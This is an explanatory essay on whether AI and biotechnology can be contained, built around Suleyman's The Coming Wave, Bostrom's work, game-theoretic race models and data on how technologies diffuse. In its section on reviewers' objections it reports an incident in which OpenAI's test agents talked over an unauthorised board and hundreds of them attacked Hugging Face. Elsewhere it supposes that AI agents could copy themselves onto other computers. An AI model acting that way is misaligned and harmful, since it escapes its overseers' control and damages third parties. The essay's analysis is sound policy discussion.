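# Can the rapid spread of AI and biotechnology be governed, and is stagnation a danger too?

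## What is being claimed about AI, biotechnology and stagnation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do what people need intelligence to do, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. Biotechnology is the practical use of living cells and their parts, and for decades it has included ways of altering genes. Both fields sped up after 2012. That year, an image-recognition program called AlexNet set off the current run of progress in AI, and biochemists showed that they could use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a place they chose. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether anyone can control the spread of such tools and what a society would risk by going without them.

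The best-known statement of the problem is *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, was running another, Inflection AI, when the book came out, and has been chief executive of Microsoft AI since 2024. Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. Their book makes three claims that are easy to confuse: AI and biotechnology will spread whatever anyone decides, human beings may stop being the main cause of change on Earth, and giving up the new technology would itself be dangerous.

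### How the two technologies work

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very long list of numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. The weights start out random. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text and has it compute a probability for every word-fragment that might come next. The software then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of repetitions, the weights hold a great deal of grammar, fact and know-how. Nobody has to label the text by hand. PicoBlog's *My review of THE COMING WAVE* quotes a passage in which Suleyman counts this as a key ingredient of the recent advances. Developers then train the model further on answers that people have rated and on tasks whose results a computer can check.

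Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, takes a data centre full of specialised chips. The training produces a file containing the model's weights. Copying it costs next to nothing, and someone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. Suleyman gives the example of a two-gigabyte image generator that runs on a laptop. The largest language models need far more expensive hardware, so not everyone with a copy can run them. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and the company cannot recall those copies.

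CRISPR changes genetic information, which is stored in DNA. A laboratory makes a short strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with about twenty letters that match the stretch of DNA it wants to change. This guide leads a cutting protein, usually Cas9, to the matching place, where the protein cuts the DNA, though it can also cut in the wrong place. When the cell repairs the break, it often makes a small error that disables the gene. If the laboratory has also supplied a template, the cell may copy the new sequence in. To target another gene, researchers order a new guide and keep the same protein, which is a large part of why the method is cheap.

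Whether a genetic edit can be inherited depends on which cells are edited. To treat sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, doctors can take blood-forming cells out of a patient, edit them and put them back. The patient's children don't inherit that change. Heritable editing alters an egg, a sperm cell or an embryo, so the resulting person can pass the change, and any mistake, on to children who had no say in it. Synthetic biology is broader and includes designing new organisms and redesigning existing ones, including microbes that can multiply by themselves. A DNA sequence is as easy to copy as an AI model's weights, but someone still has to make the molecule and get it working in a living thing.

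### The argument in five premises

Taken apart, the argument of *The Coming Wave* runs as follows.

1. Foundational technologies become cheaper and easier to use, and then they spread. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that almost all of them have done so, from ploughs to phones.
2. AI and synthetic biology will do the same. Four features make them harder to hold back than earlier inventions (they are general in use, fast to improve, lopsided in their effects and increasingly autonomous), and states, companies and scientists all have strong reasons to press on.
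3. Uncontrolled spread invites catastrophe, because small groups or single people gain the means to launch large cyberattacks or start an engineered pandemic.
4. Control strict enough to prevent this invites dystopia, since a state would have to watch everyone all the time.
5. Forgoing the technology is dangerous too, because, Suleyman maintains, stagnant societies tend to collapse.

The first two claims are predictions about how technology spreads, and history and current data can support or undermine them. The other three are warnings, each of which rules out a possible solution. The warnings need different evidence from the predictions, and someone can accept the predictions while doubting any of the warnings.

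Suleyman supports his warning of catastrophe with an account of a seminar he attended shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor with more than twenty years' experience said that machines for making DNA now cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a garage bench, and that one person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The audience objected that such diseases must be hard to create, and that someone could lock down the databases or secure the hardware. Suleyman took this as a case of what he calls pessimism aversion, the habit of looking away from dark possibilities. He may be right, but the objections were also factual claims, and diagnosing the people who made them does not show that the claims were wrong. Suleyman concedes that each of the disasters he lists may be unlikely, and rests his case on their size.

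Suleyman makes a separate claim about humanity's place, which none of the five premises establishes. As AI systems take on more of the world's thinking and acting, people may cease to be the main force that changes the planet. PicoBlog quotes him as saying that "human beings may no longer be the primary planetary drivers". He also predicts that most of our daily interactions will be with AIs. That could happen even if people remain the main force, since those who talk mostly to AIs may still be giving them orders.

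### What containment means, and whether it is possible

Suleyman and Bhaskar's glossary defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), a chapter the publisher released separately, extends this to any stage of development or deployment and includes preventing a technology from spreading in the first place. The term was used earlier in the Cold War, and *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review* (Shapiro, 2023) begins with George Kennan, the American diplomat whose 1946 telegram from Moscow led to a policy of resisting any growth in Soviet influence. Kennan's containment meant stopping a rival from expanding, but Suleyman's also includes monitoring a technology or eliminating it altogether.

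Three more of the book's terms depend on this one:

- The containment problem is the tendency of technology to spread widely, in waves, with effects that nobody can predict or control.
- The dilemma is the growing likelihood that new technologies, and even their absence, lead to catastrophe or dystopia.
- The narrow path is the chance of a balance between openness and closure that avoids both.

Suleyman and Bhaskar give a second version of the dilemma in their first chapter, as a choice between catastrophe through openness and dystopia through control. They say that powerful technology brings one or the other sooner or later. The glossary's version adds the danger of going without new technology. Evidence that stagnation is harmless would therefore refute the glossary's version but not the first chapter's.

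The first chapter of Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". At the end of the first chapter, Suleyman says that containment is not possible "on the face of it" and then that, for everyone's sake, it must be. The "must" expresses a need and is not evidence that containment can be achieved. The two claims can be reconciled through the twelfth chapter, where, according to akos.ma's *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*, a chapter-by-chapter digest with quotations, Suleyman calls the most secure forms of containment unacceptable because they lead to authoritarian rule. On that reading, containment is possible by means nobody should accept, and it remains open whether a less oppressive form would be enough.

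Still, he is inconsistent about how much can be done. PicoBlog quotes him as saying that until someone finds a way to dismantle the incentives behind AI and CRISPR, people can't refuse to build them, and perhaps can't even slow down. Yet *AI's Wave*, a review by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024) in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes his closing proposals as saying that "the wave can be slowed", for some time and in some areas. A line that readers have collected in Goodreads' *The Coming Wave Quotes* describes the task as "not to ride or vainly stop the wave but to sculpt it".

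He sells AI, so he has an interest in people believing that it is coming anyway and that doing without it would be a disaster. He also knows the incentives he describes from the inside, and he admits in the book that he is biased about how much the subject matters. In 2026 he asked for more restraint than he thought likely in the book. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reported his call for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety and to disclose to third parties how capable their models are. "If we can’t align it we should not build it," he told the news site Axios, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). To align a model is to make it reliably pursue the goals people set for it. His statement is about what companies ought to do, so it doesn't settle whether competition will keep them from doing it, as the book predicted.

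Suleyman has also begun to use "containment" differently. In the interview summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, it means limiting a particular AI system's autonomy, deciding which tools it may use and keeping it inside its intended environment. This is an engineering task for the company that owns the system. Containing a whole technology is a political task that involves every other company and state, and success at one task would not bring success at the other.

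### Stages of spread and strengths of governing

Much of the dispute becomes clearer if we separate invention, diffusion and use. Invention is making the first working version of a technology. Diffusion is its spread from the first makers to other makers and users. Use is what people do with it, which may not be what the inventor intended. Suleyman writes that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music. A technology can also spread faster to users than to makers. Hundreds of millions of people may use an AI model over the internet while only a handful of companies can make one.

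Governing also comes in different strengths, and "containment" covers them all.

| Strength | What it means | Example in AI | Example in biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Let the technology spread, but shape its design or purpose | Pay for research on safer models | Fund treatments that edit only body cells |
| Slowing | Delay a step without ruling it out | Require tests before each release | Declare a moratorium for some years |
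| Restricting access | Limit who may have it | Keep weights on guarded servers | Sell risky DNA sequences only to approved laboratories |
| Stopping | Prevent anyone from making or using it | Ban training above a set size | Ban heritable editing for good |

Suleyman's fear of a surveillance state fits best with the bottom row, and with cases where many people already have the means. If only a few firms can make something, inspectors can watch those firms and leave everyone else alone. So the dilemma gets worse as the technology spreads, and Suleyman makes a similar point when he writes that the narrow path shrinks as the technology gets cheaper.

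That makes early action attractive, but it has a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, people have built businesses, jobs, habits and laws around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, Suleyman notes that early car enthusiasts praised the engine for ridding the streets of horse dung and had no conception of global warming. When the warming became apparent, whole cities had grown up around driving.

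Suleyman's point that makers quickly lose control of their inventions is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse if they proved mistaken, rather than conclude that control was hopeless. By that standard, publishing a model's weights and editing an embryo are both unusually serious steps, because nobody can recall the copies or be sure of undoing an edit once it is inherited.

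### What reviewers objected to

The most damaging charge, made by Brad Worley in his review *The Coming Wave* for the US Air Force's Air University, is that Suleyman overstates the threat from both technologies, dwells on worst cases and neglects the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. Worley also faults the lack of detailed discussion of synthetic biology, which is supposed to be half of the wave. Events have since weakened the charge of exaggeration about AI. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised board, and some 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to TecnoAndroid. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as reported in Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s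 ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. The episode is evidence that a developer can lose control of its own systems. But these agents belonged to one of the richest AI companies in the world, so we can learn little from the episode about what happens when many people have cheap copies, and it has no bearing on biotechnology.

The LessWrong review *The Coming Wave* complains instead that Suleyman is mostly vague about what failure would look like. The threats he names do range from weakened nation-states to a billion deaths, and a control worth accepting to prevent a billion deaths might be absurd as a way to keep nation-states strong.

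Mitcham and Fuchs think historians of technology would find the wave metaphor in Suleyman's book simplistic. They criticise most sharply the ten steps toward containment at the end, many of which they call naive. Suleyman wants an Apollo programme for AI safety, but landing on the Moon was a definite engineering goal, and they think AI safety is more like lifting people out of poverty, which is far messier. They wonder whether he is showing the pessimism aversion he warns others against.

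Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood (2025), in their review *The Coming Wave*, accept Suleyman's statement of the containment problem but reject his reliance on the nation-state, because no single country can contain abilities that almost anyone may eventually have. They differ from him partly in emphasis, since Suleyman also calls for international treaties. But Khooshabeh and Underwood go further, and want states to give up some of their sovereignty to cooperate.

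## Why might their spread be inevitable?

People who expect AI and biotechnology to spread whatever anyone decides usually give one of four reasons: falling costs, strong incentives, special features of the two technologies, or the way knowledge builds up over the very long run. The extreme form of this reasoning is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies can only adapt to it.

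### Falling cost

Suleyman and Bhaskar call it a "seemingly immutable law" that foundational technologies get cheaper and spread. This happens because makers learn from practice, rivals undercut one another, and suppliers turn what was once a craft into a product customers can order. Lower prices bring in more buyers, whose money pays for further improvement. Eventually, a ban would have to reach the many people who can get the technology.

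The argument that foundational technologies inevitably spread relies on biased examples. People call the plough and the phone foundational because they spread, so a list of foundational technologies leaves out inventions that didn't. A fair test would start with inventions that looked promising when they were new and count how many caught on. Cost can also fall for one part of a technology and not for another. Cheap CRISPR guides haven't made treatments cheap, and cheap copies of a model's weights don't make it cheaper to train a better model. Price isn't the only barrier, either. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of different characters, and the method had far less effect in China than it later had in Europe.

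### Incentives

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that competition between states, large financial rewards and a research culture of open publication drive people to develop AI and biotechnology. Need is a fourth motive, because they expect AI and synthetic biology to help with climate change, ageing populations and the food supply. They conclude that so many states, companies and groups have at least one of these motives that some will go ahead despite any attempt at regulation.

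This argument gives good reason to expect that these technologies will be invented, but weaker reason to expect that they will spread. Only the scientists' wish to publish directly favours open access. A company that wants profit has a reason to keep its best model to itself, and a government that wants a military lead has a reason to keep its research secret. Rivalry may lead five countries to build the same thing separately without making it available to the public.

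Incentives also change. Governments alter them with taxes, liability, prizes and prison sentences, and fear of a disaster is an incentive too. Need is the hardest motive to counter, because a government that withholds a treatment from sick people harms them, and they will object.

### The four features

Suleyman and Bhaskar have names for the four features that, in their view, set AI and synthetic biology apart from earlier inventions.

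- Asymmetry means that a small, cheap effort can have enormous effects, as when one person releases a pathogen.
- Hyper-evolution is improvement so fast that rules written for one version are out of date when the next arrives.
- Omni-use means that one tool serves many purposes. A model that teaches chemistry to a student can also teach it to a poisoner, so a ban aimed at the poisoner hits the student.
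- Autonomy is the ability to act without a person directing each step. AI agents have it to some degree, and so does an engineered microbe that multiplies.

Omni-use makes spread more likely because it gives almost every industry a reason to want the technology, and hyper-evolution does so because the technology changes faster than regulators can respond. Asymmetry mainly makes spread more dangerous, which gives governments a stronger reason to prevent it. Autonomy could let a technology spread by itself, if an AI agent copied itself onto other computers or a microbe escaped from a laboratory, but a CRISPR kit does nothing until someone uses it. Hyper-evolution also describes biology less well than software, because researchers have to wait for cells to grow, however quickly a computer produces the design.

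The larger gap in the argument is the step from "harder to contain" to "impossible to contain". To justify it, Suleyman and Bhaskar would have to show how much control is still possible given these features, and they can't do that by comparing AI and biotechnology with earlier inventions.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful of the four arguments. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposes a "technological completion conjecture". Under this conjecture, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease".

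He reasons that there is usually more than one way to reach a capability. If funders neglect a line of research, scientists may reach the same capability indirectly, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Today's funding decisions can therefore hasten or delay a capability but not prevent it. Cases of simultaneous invention lend this some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would very likely have had telephones even if Bell had given up. But such cases only show that an invention can survive the loss of one inventor. They are weak evidence about what would happen if everyone able to make something agreed not to.

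Bostrom points out two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even as science in general continues. A permanent and effective worldwide ban on one line of research would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is assuming their conclusion.

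Even if Bostrom's conjecture is true, it implies less than people often infer. He gives no date, and he adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. He also thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws in force when they do. The conjecture would hold even if only one laboratory obtained each capability, so it does not imply that technologies will spread to many makers or users. It also applies only if scientific progress does not stop through collapse or stagnation.

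### The race between rivals

Rivalry can push people into building something that all of them would prefer nobody built. Economists call this a collective-action problem. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back or press on with a risky system. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B presses on |
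|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A presses on | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 4 for pressing on. If B presses on, A gets 0 for holding back and 1 for pressing on. So whatever B does, A does better by pressing on, and the same is true for B. Both press on and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each company would gain by breaking the promise.

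Verification can solve it if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year with no fixed end, and each counts next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's. Each holds back until it catches the other cheating, and then presses on for good. A cheat collects 4 a year until the other company finds out, and 1 a year afterwards. Write T for the yearly payoff from pressing on alone, k for the number of years that cheating stays hidden, and δ for the 90 per cent. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when

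δ^k ≥ (T − 3) / (T − 1).

When T is 4, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least eleven years, but when T is 12, two years are enough. The case for a stable agreement on AI therefore depends heavily on how much the leader stands to gain. Someone who thinks a short lead would bring lasting dominance should expect inspectors to have very little time to catch cheating, and threats of later punishment to do little to deter it.

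Shared fear also changes the game. Suppose both companies believe that if either presses on, it risks a disaster with an expected loss of 2 points for each of them. That takes 2 points from every payoff except those for mutual restraint. Pressing on alone now brings A only 2, so if B holds back, A would rather hold back as well. But if B presses on, A gets −1 by joining in and −2 by holding back, so it joins in. Mutual restraint and a race are now both stable, and which one happens depends on whether each company trusts the other to hold back.

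With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If the expected loss from a disaster is D points, the threshold is 1/D, so the companies need less trust in each other when they expect a larger loss. At 10 points, for example, A needs only 10 per cent confidence that B will hold back.

Trust is also easier with few players. If each rival is 90 per cent likely to hold back and decides independently, a player with two rivals can be 81 per cent confident that both will hold back. With nineteen rivals, confidence that all will hold back falls to 14 per cent. If players hold back only when they are at least 50 per cent confident that all the others will, an agreement would survive among three players but not among twenty. For frontier AI, the size of the group depends largely on how many players can get enough advanced chips.

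### When one actor is enough

A technology can be released even if nobody is selfish. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group of agents who care only about the common good, any of whom can take some important step alone. They show that if each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best.

Dangerous technologies may spread because people's estimates of the harm differ. Suppose several laboratories know how to make a virus more contagious and are deciding whether to publish the method. Most may judge, correctly, that publication would do more harm than good, but the laboratory that most underestimates the harm can still publish on its own. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone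 else thought the item was worth less.

The more capable actors there are, the less likely it is that all of them will abstain. If each abstains with a probability of 0.9, independently of the rest, the chance that all three actors in a group abstain is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. With twenty actors it falls to 12 per cent, even though each one is just as careful.

Real actors don't decide independently, because they read the same journals, fear the same regulators and talk to each other. If they all followed one common judgement, the chance that everyone abstains would stay at 90 per cent regardless of their number. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose that the whole field is cautious half the time, when each actor abstains with a probability of 0.98, and permissive the other half, when that probability is 0.82. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all twenty abstain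 rises from 12 to 34 per cent. For three actors, it rises only from 73 to 75 per cent. Shared norms therefore help most where there are many actors. They don't remove the danger, since when the field is permissive, the chance that at least one of the twenty goes ahead is 98 per cent.

One laboratory's caution can also encourage haste in others, because scientists compete to be first and one laboratory's decision to withhold results may make publication more valuable to another. The chance that everyone abstains falls over time. If three actors each abstain with a probability of 0.9 every year, independently, the chance that all of them abstain for ten years is only 4 per cent. But a laboratory that refused last year because of a law or a settled policy will probably refuse again, so the chance is higher where institutions are stable.

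As a remedy, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the paper, proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that history doesn't support such a principle, and says the paper concedes this. The objection has some force, because many useful discoveries came from people who ignored the consensus. It is less convincing for an irreversible step that could kill millions, since one such mistake could outweigh many successes.

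### From "likely" to "certain"

Cost, incentives, rivalry and the unilateralist's curse are all reasons to expect that AI and biotechnology will spread if nobody intervenes. "Inevitable" means that they will spread whatever anyone does. The evidence for the first claim is often good, but writers move from it to the second without giving further evidence. Suleyman and Bhaskar go within a page from describing what almost every foundational technology has done to calling expansion the "inherent nature of technology". Yet later in the same chapter they write that when technology damages a society, the failure lies in the context, including how people govern the technology, rather than in the technology itself. To show that spread is inevitable, they would have to show that the best feasible attempts at control fail, and people have held some technologies back.

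In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Fisher and Severini trace the sources of confidence that AI is inevitable. They study a dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. The dispute is between "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. Each camp's position has a strong version, held with certainty, and a weaker one, stated in probabilities.

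The transformationalist forecasts have a long history. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had begun by extrapolating from the growth of coal mining, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, declared in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was inevitable, after which human life would be unrecognisable. Ten years later he attributed it to constant acceleration, machines that design better machines, and people's desire to get ahead of their competitors. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argued that each curve gives way to a steeper one, so progress as a whole stays exponential.

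According to Fisher and Severini, such forecasts depend on three questions that technical knowledge can't settle. Can something non-biological be intelligent, and would we know if it were? How far ahead is it reasonable to extrapolate? Will new ideas keep overcoming the bottlenecks that slow research? They find Suleyman unclear on why growth must continue, since he sometimes treats it as a property of technology and sometimes explains it by demand, cost and incentives. Explaining growth by incentives is easier to test, but it implies that different incentives would bring a different result.

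Sceptics make historical assumptions too. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, a forecaster who relies on S-curves, fitted one to internet adoption in 2005 and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent. In the United States, use is now around 92 per cent and still rising. That mistake supports those who expect technologies to keep spreading. Fisher and Severini's criticism also applies more to forecasts of AGI than to the claim that AI will diffuse, because today's models could reach every country even if nobody built a better one.

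Their most important point is that believing a technology is inevitable can help make it so. People who are certain AGI is coming have a powerful reason to get there first, and Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The game with shared fear shows how this could happen. A company holds back only if it thinks its rival might hold back too, so a company that considers the technology unstoppable will not hold back.

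The race to build the atomic bomb began with a warning. The historian G. Pascal Zachary recounts it in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that very powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. Roosevelt's government eventually set up the Manhattan Project to beat Germany to the bomb. Germany never made a sustained effort to build one, and Einstein came to regret signing. But Roosevelt couldn't have known that, and if he had held back while Germany built a bomb, the result might have been far worse.

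Zachary finds determinism almost everywhere in American talk about AI. Even Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the rich in response, describes AI as a force acting on society from outside. Most scholars of technology hold instead that societies shape their tools through many choices and negotiations. Zachary revives a complaint by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote some 25 years ago that these scholars' theories are useful for studying past choices but "distinctly impotent" when it comes to present ones. Winner had a point, because knowing that people could have chosen differently in the past isn't enough to work out how to choose differently now, under competition.

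*We should all be Luddites* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, urges journalists, academics, policymakers and teachers to stop repeating corporate claims of inevitability. It also objects to describing AI as a race, because ordinary people have been "drafted into that race without their consent". The payoff table above has the same defect, since it includes only two players and leaves out everyone else who would live with the result.

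### Inevitability in the US Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined how such talk entered American lawmaking. She studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then sorted passages from the hearings into themes, looking for ideas about AI that witnesses and senators shared. Three ideas kept coming up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

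William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, contrasted giving society time to adjust with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach calls this a false choice because it leaves out the option of not building the system, though she grants that Altman never called AI inevitable outright. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said about a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with almost no one enforcing the law. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led senators to dismiss laws that would slow AI or limit the power of the companies building it.

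The study is good evidence that this way of talking was present and that senators took it up. It can't show how common the talk was, because Leach coded the testimony alone and gives no counts for the themes. She also writes at one point that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 names. Transcripts also can't establish that the talk changed anyone's vote. Blumenthal may have doubted a pause for other reasons, such as his knowledge of the Senate.

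Companies that call their product unstoppable have an interest in being believed, but the competitive pressure on them can still be real. In the payoff table, a company that sincerely wants restraint still loses by holding back alone. Blumenthal's gold rush describes that situation fairly well, and legislators can supply the law enforcement it lacks. A company's response to regulation is a rough test of whether the pressure is real or an excuse. If it presses on only because it fears its rivals, it should welcome a rule that binds all of them equally and lets inspectors check, so a company that opposes such a rule probably wants the gains for itself.

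Leach thinks industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as inevitable but also so fragile that strict regulation would stall it. The two descriptions can be consistent if the witnesses meant that American rules would stall American companies while development continued in China. But then they are claiming only that one country can't hold AI back alone, which is as much a reason to seek an agreement with China as to avoid regulation at home.

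## How fast do AI and gene editing actually spread?

People who call the spread of AI and biotechnology unstoppable can find figures to support them, and so can people who call it hype. Part of the reason is that "spread" can mean four different things:

- Copying is how soon other makers can match the leader's best work.
- Price is what a fixed result costs, and how fast that cost falls.
- Access is how many people could use the technology if they wanted to.
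- Effective use is how many people use it in a way that makes a real difference to their work, health or output.

Access to a technology can be far more widespread than its effective use. Hundreds of millions of people may have a chatbot that few of them use for anything important. Someone trying to keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands should worry mainly about copying, price and access, while an economist forecasting growth should look at effective use.

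### Two centuries of adoption

The usual historical benchmark is *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Records seldom show when a country first used a technology. In a draft of the paper that put the average at 47 years, Comin and Hobijn (2008) therefore estimated the date from how much of the technology the country used later. In their model, new versions of a technology add a lot at first and less as time goes on, so the curve of its use bends, and they dated its arrival from the shape of the bend. The technologies came from transport, telecommunications, computing, health care, steel and electricity. The method gave a precise and believable date for two thirds of the 1,278 pairs of a technology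 and a country.

Lags vary widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies account for 54 per cent of the variance and differences between countries for only 18 per cent. Comin and Hobijn also found that lags had been getting shorter throughout the two centuries, starting long before computers or post-war globalisation. A short lag for AI would therefore continue an old trend, and wouldn't by itself show that AI is unlike earlier inventions.

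*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Some of its estimates are below.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines (spindles) | 1779 | 117 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
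| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The figures make the newest technologies appear to spread faster than they do. Mobile operators launched 4G in 2009 and the data stop in 2023, so no measured lag for 4G can exceed 14 years, and countries that take longer are left out of the average. For mobile networks, Fink and colleagues count everyone living within reach of a signal, which measures access rather than use. They say the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. But the only two technologies from after 2000 in their table are 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years, so the source of the 15-year figure is unclear.

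A country can also adopt a technology but use it little. Developing economies use the technologies in the sample about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do, although they have caught up on mobile networks.

Neither study included AI or gene editing. The technologies in the data most similar to AI are personal computers and the internet, with lags of 14 and 6 years. Those most similar to gene editing are transplants and heart surgery, with lags of 13 to 19 years, but each of these estimates comes from only 16 to 24 countries.

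### How soon others match the best AI models

AI developers match each other's best models within months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, much as exam boards compare candidates who sat different papers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI had earlier measured the lag at three months, or about 7 points. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

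Such estimates are rough for any single model. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, in April 2026. It scores 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But the margin of error on Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. That range is wider than the whole gap between open and closed models, so the average is more reliable than any one comparison.

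Four months probably understates the lag for some of the abilities that worry governments most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. There is also evidence that public tests make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a gap almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers can't tune their models to. Poor hosting may explain some of the difference, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may work less well.

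According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The newsletter criticises the index, and a comparison by the US government's AI testing centre, for relying on simple set-ups. Developers train their models to work inside elaborate coding tools, so a test without those tools only partly shows what people can do with either kind of model.

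If the cybersecurity estimate is right, defenders have about half a year between the first closed model that can do something dangerous and the first comparable model that anyone can download. That is enough time to repair some software but not to negotiate a treaty. The delay would lengthen if the small number of companies that publish their models' weights stopped doing so. Epoch's data include at least nine developers with a model that scores above the original GPT-4 of 2023, and all nine are American or Chinese.

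### What AI costs and who has it

The price of using an AI model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in under two years, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. It dropped from $20 per million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024.

Training a model of a given quality takes less computing power too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, with less than a quarter of the computation it used for GPT-4. The newer model scores about 15 points higher, which complicates any rule that uses computing power to decide which models are dangerous. The comparison leaves out the computation OpenAI used for the models and research in between.

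These price drops apply to a fixed level of ability. The best models at any given time are still expensive, and recent models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A difficult question can therefore cost more than it used to, even though each token costs less.

Access has grown almost as fast as prices have fallen. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's population, less than three years after its launch. AI had a large advantage over electricity and cars, which needed new power lines and roads, because people could reach ChatGPT through phones, computers and networks that had already spread over decades.

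Effective use is harder to count, and small changes in a survey question can change the result a lot. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that autumn about 10 per cent said yes. It then began asking about AI use in any business function, and about 18 per cent said yes. Most of the increase must come from the new wording, because the broader question includes firms that use a chatbot only to draft job advertisements.

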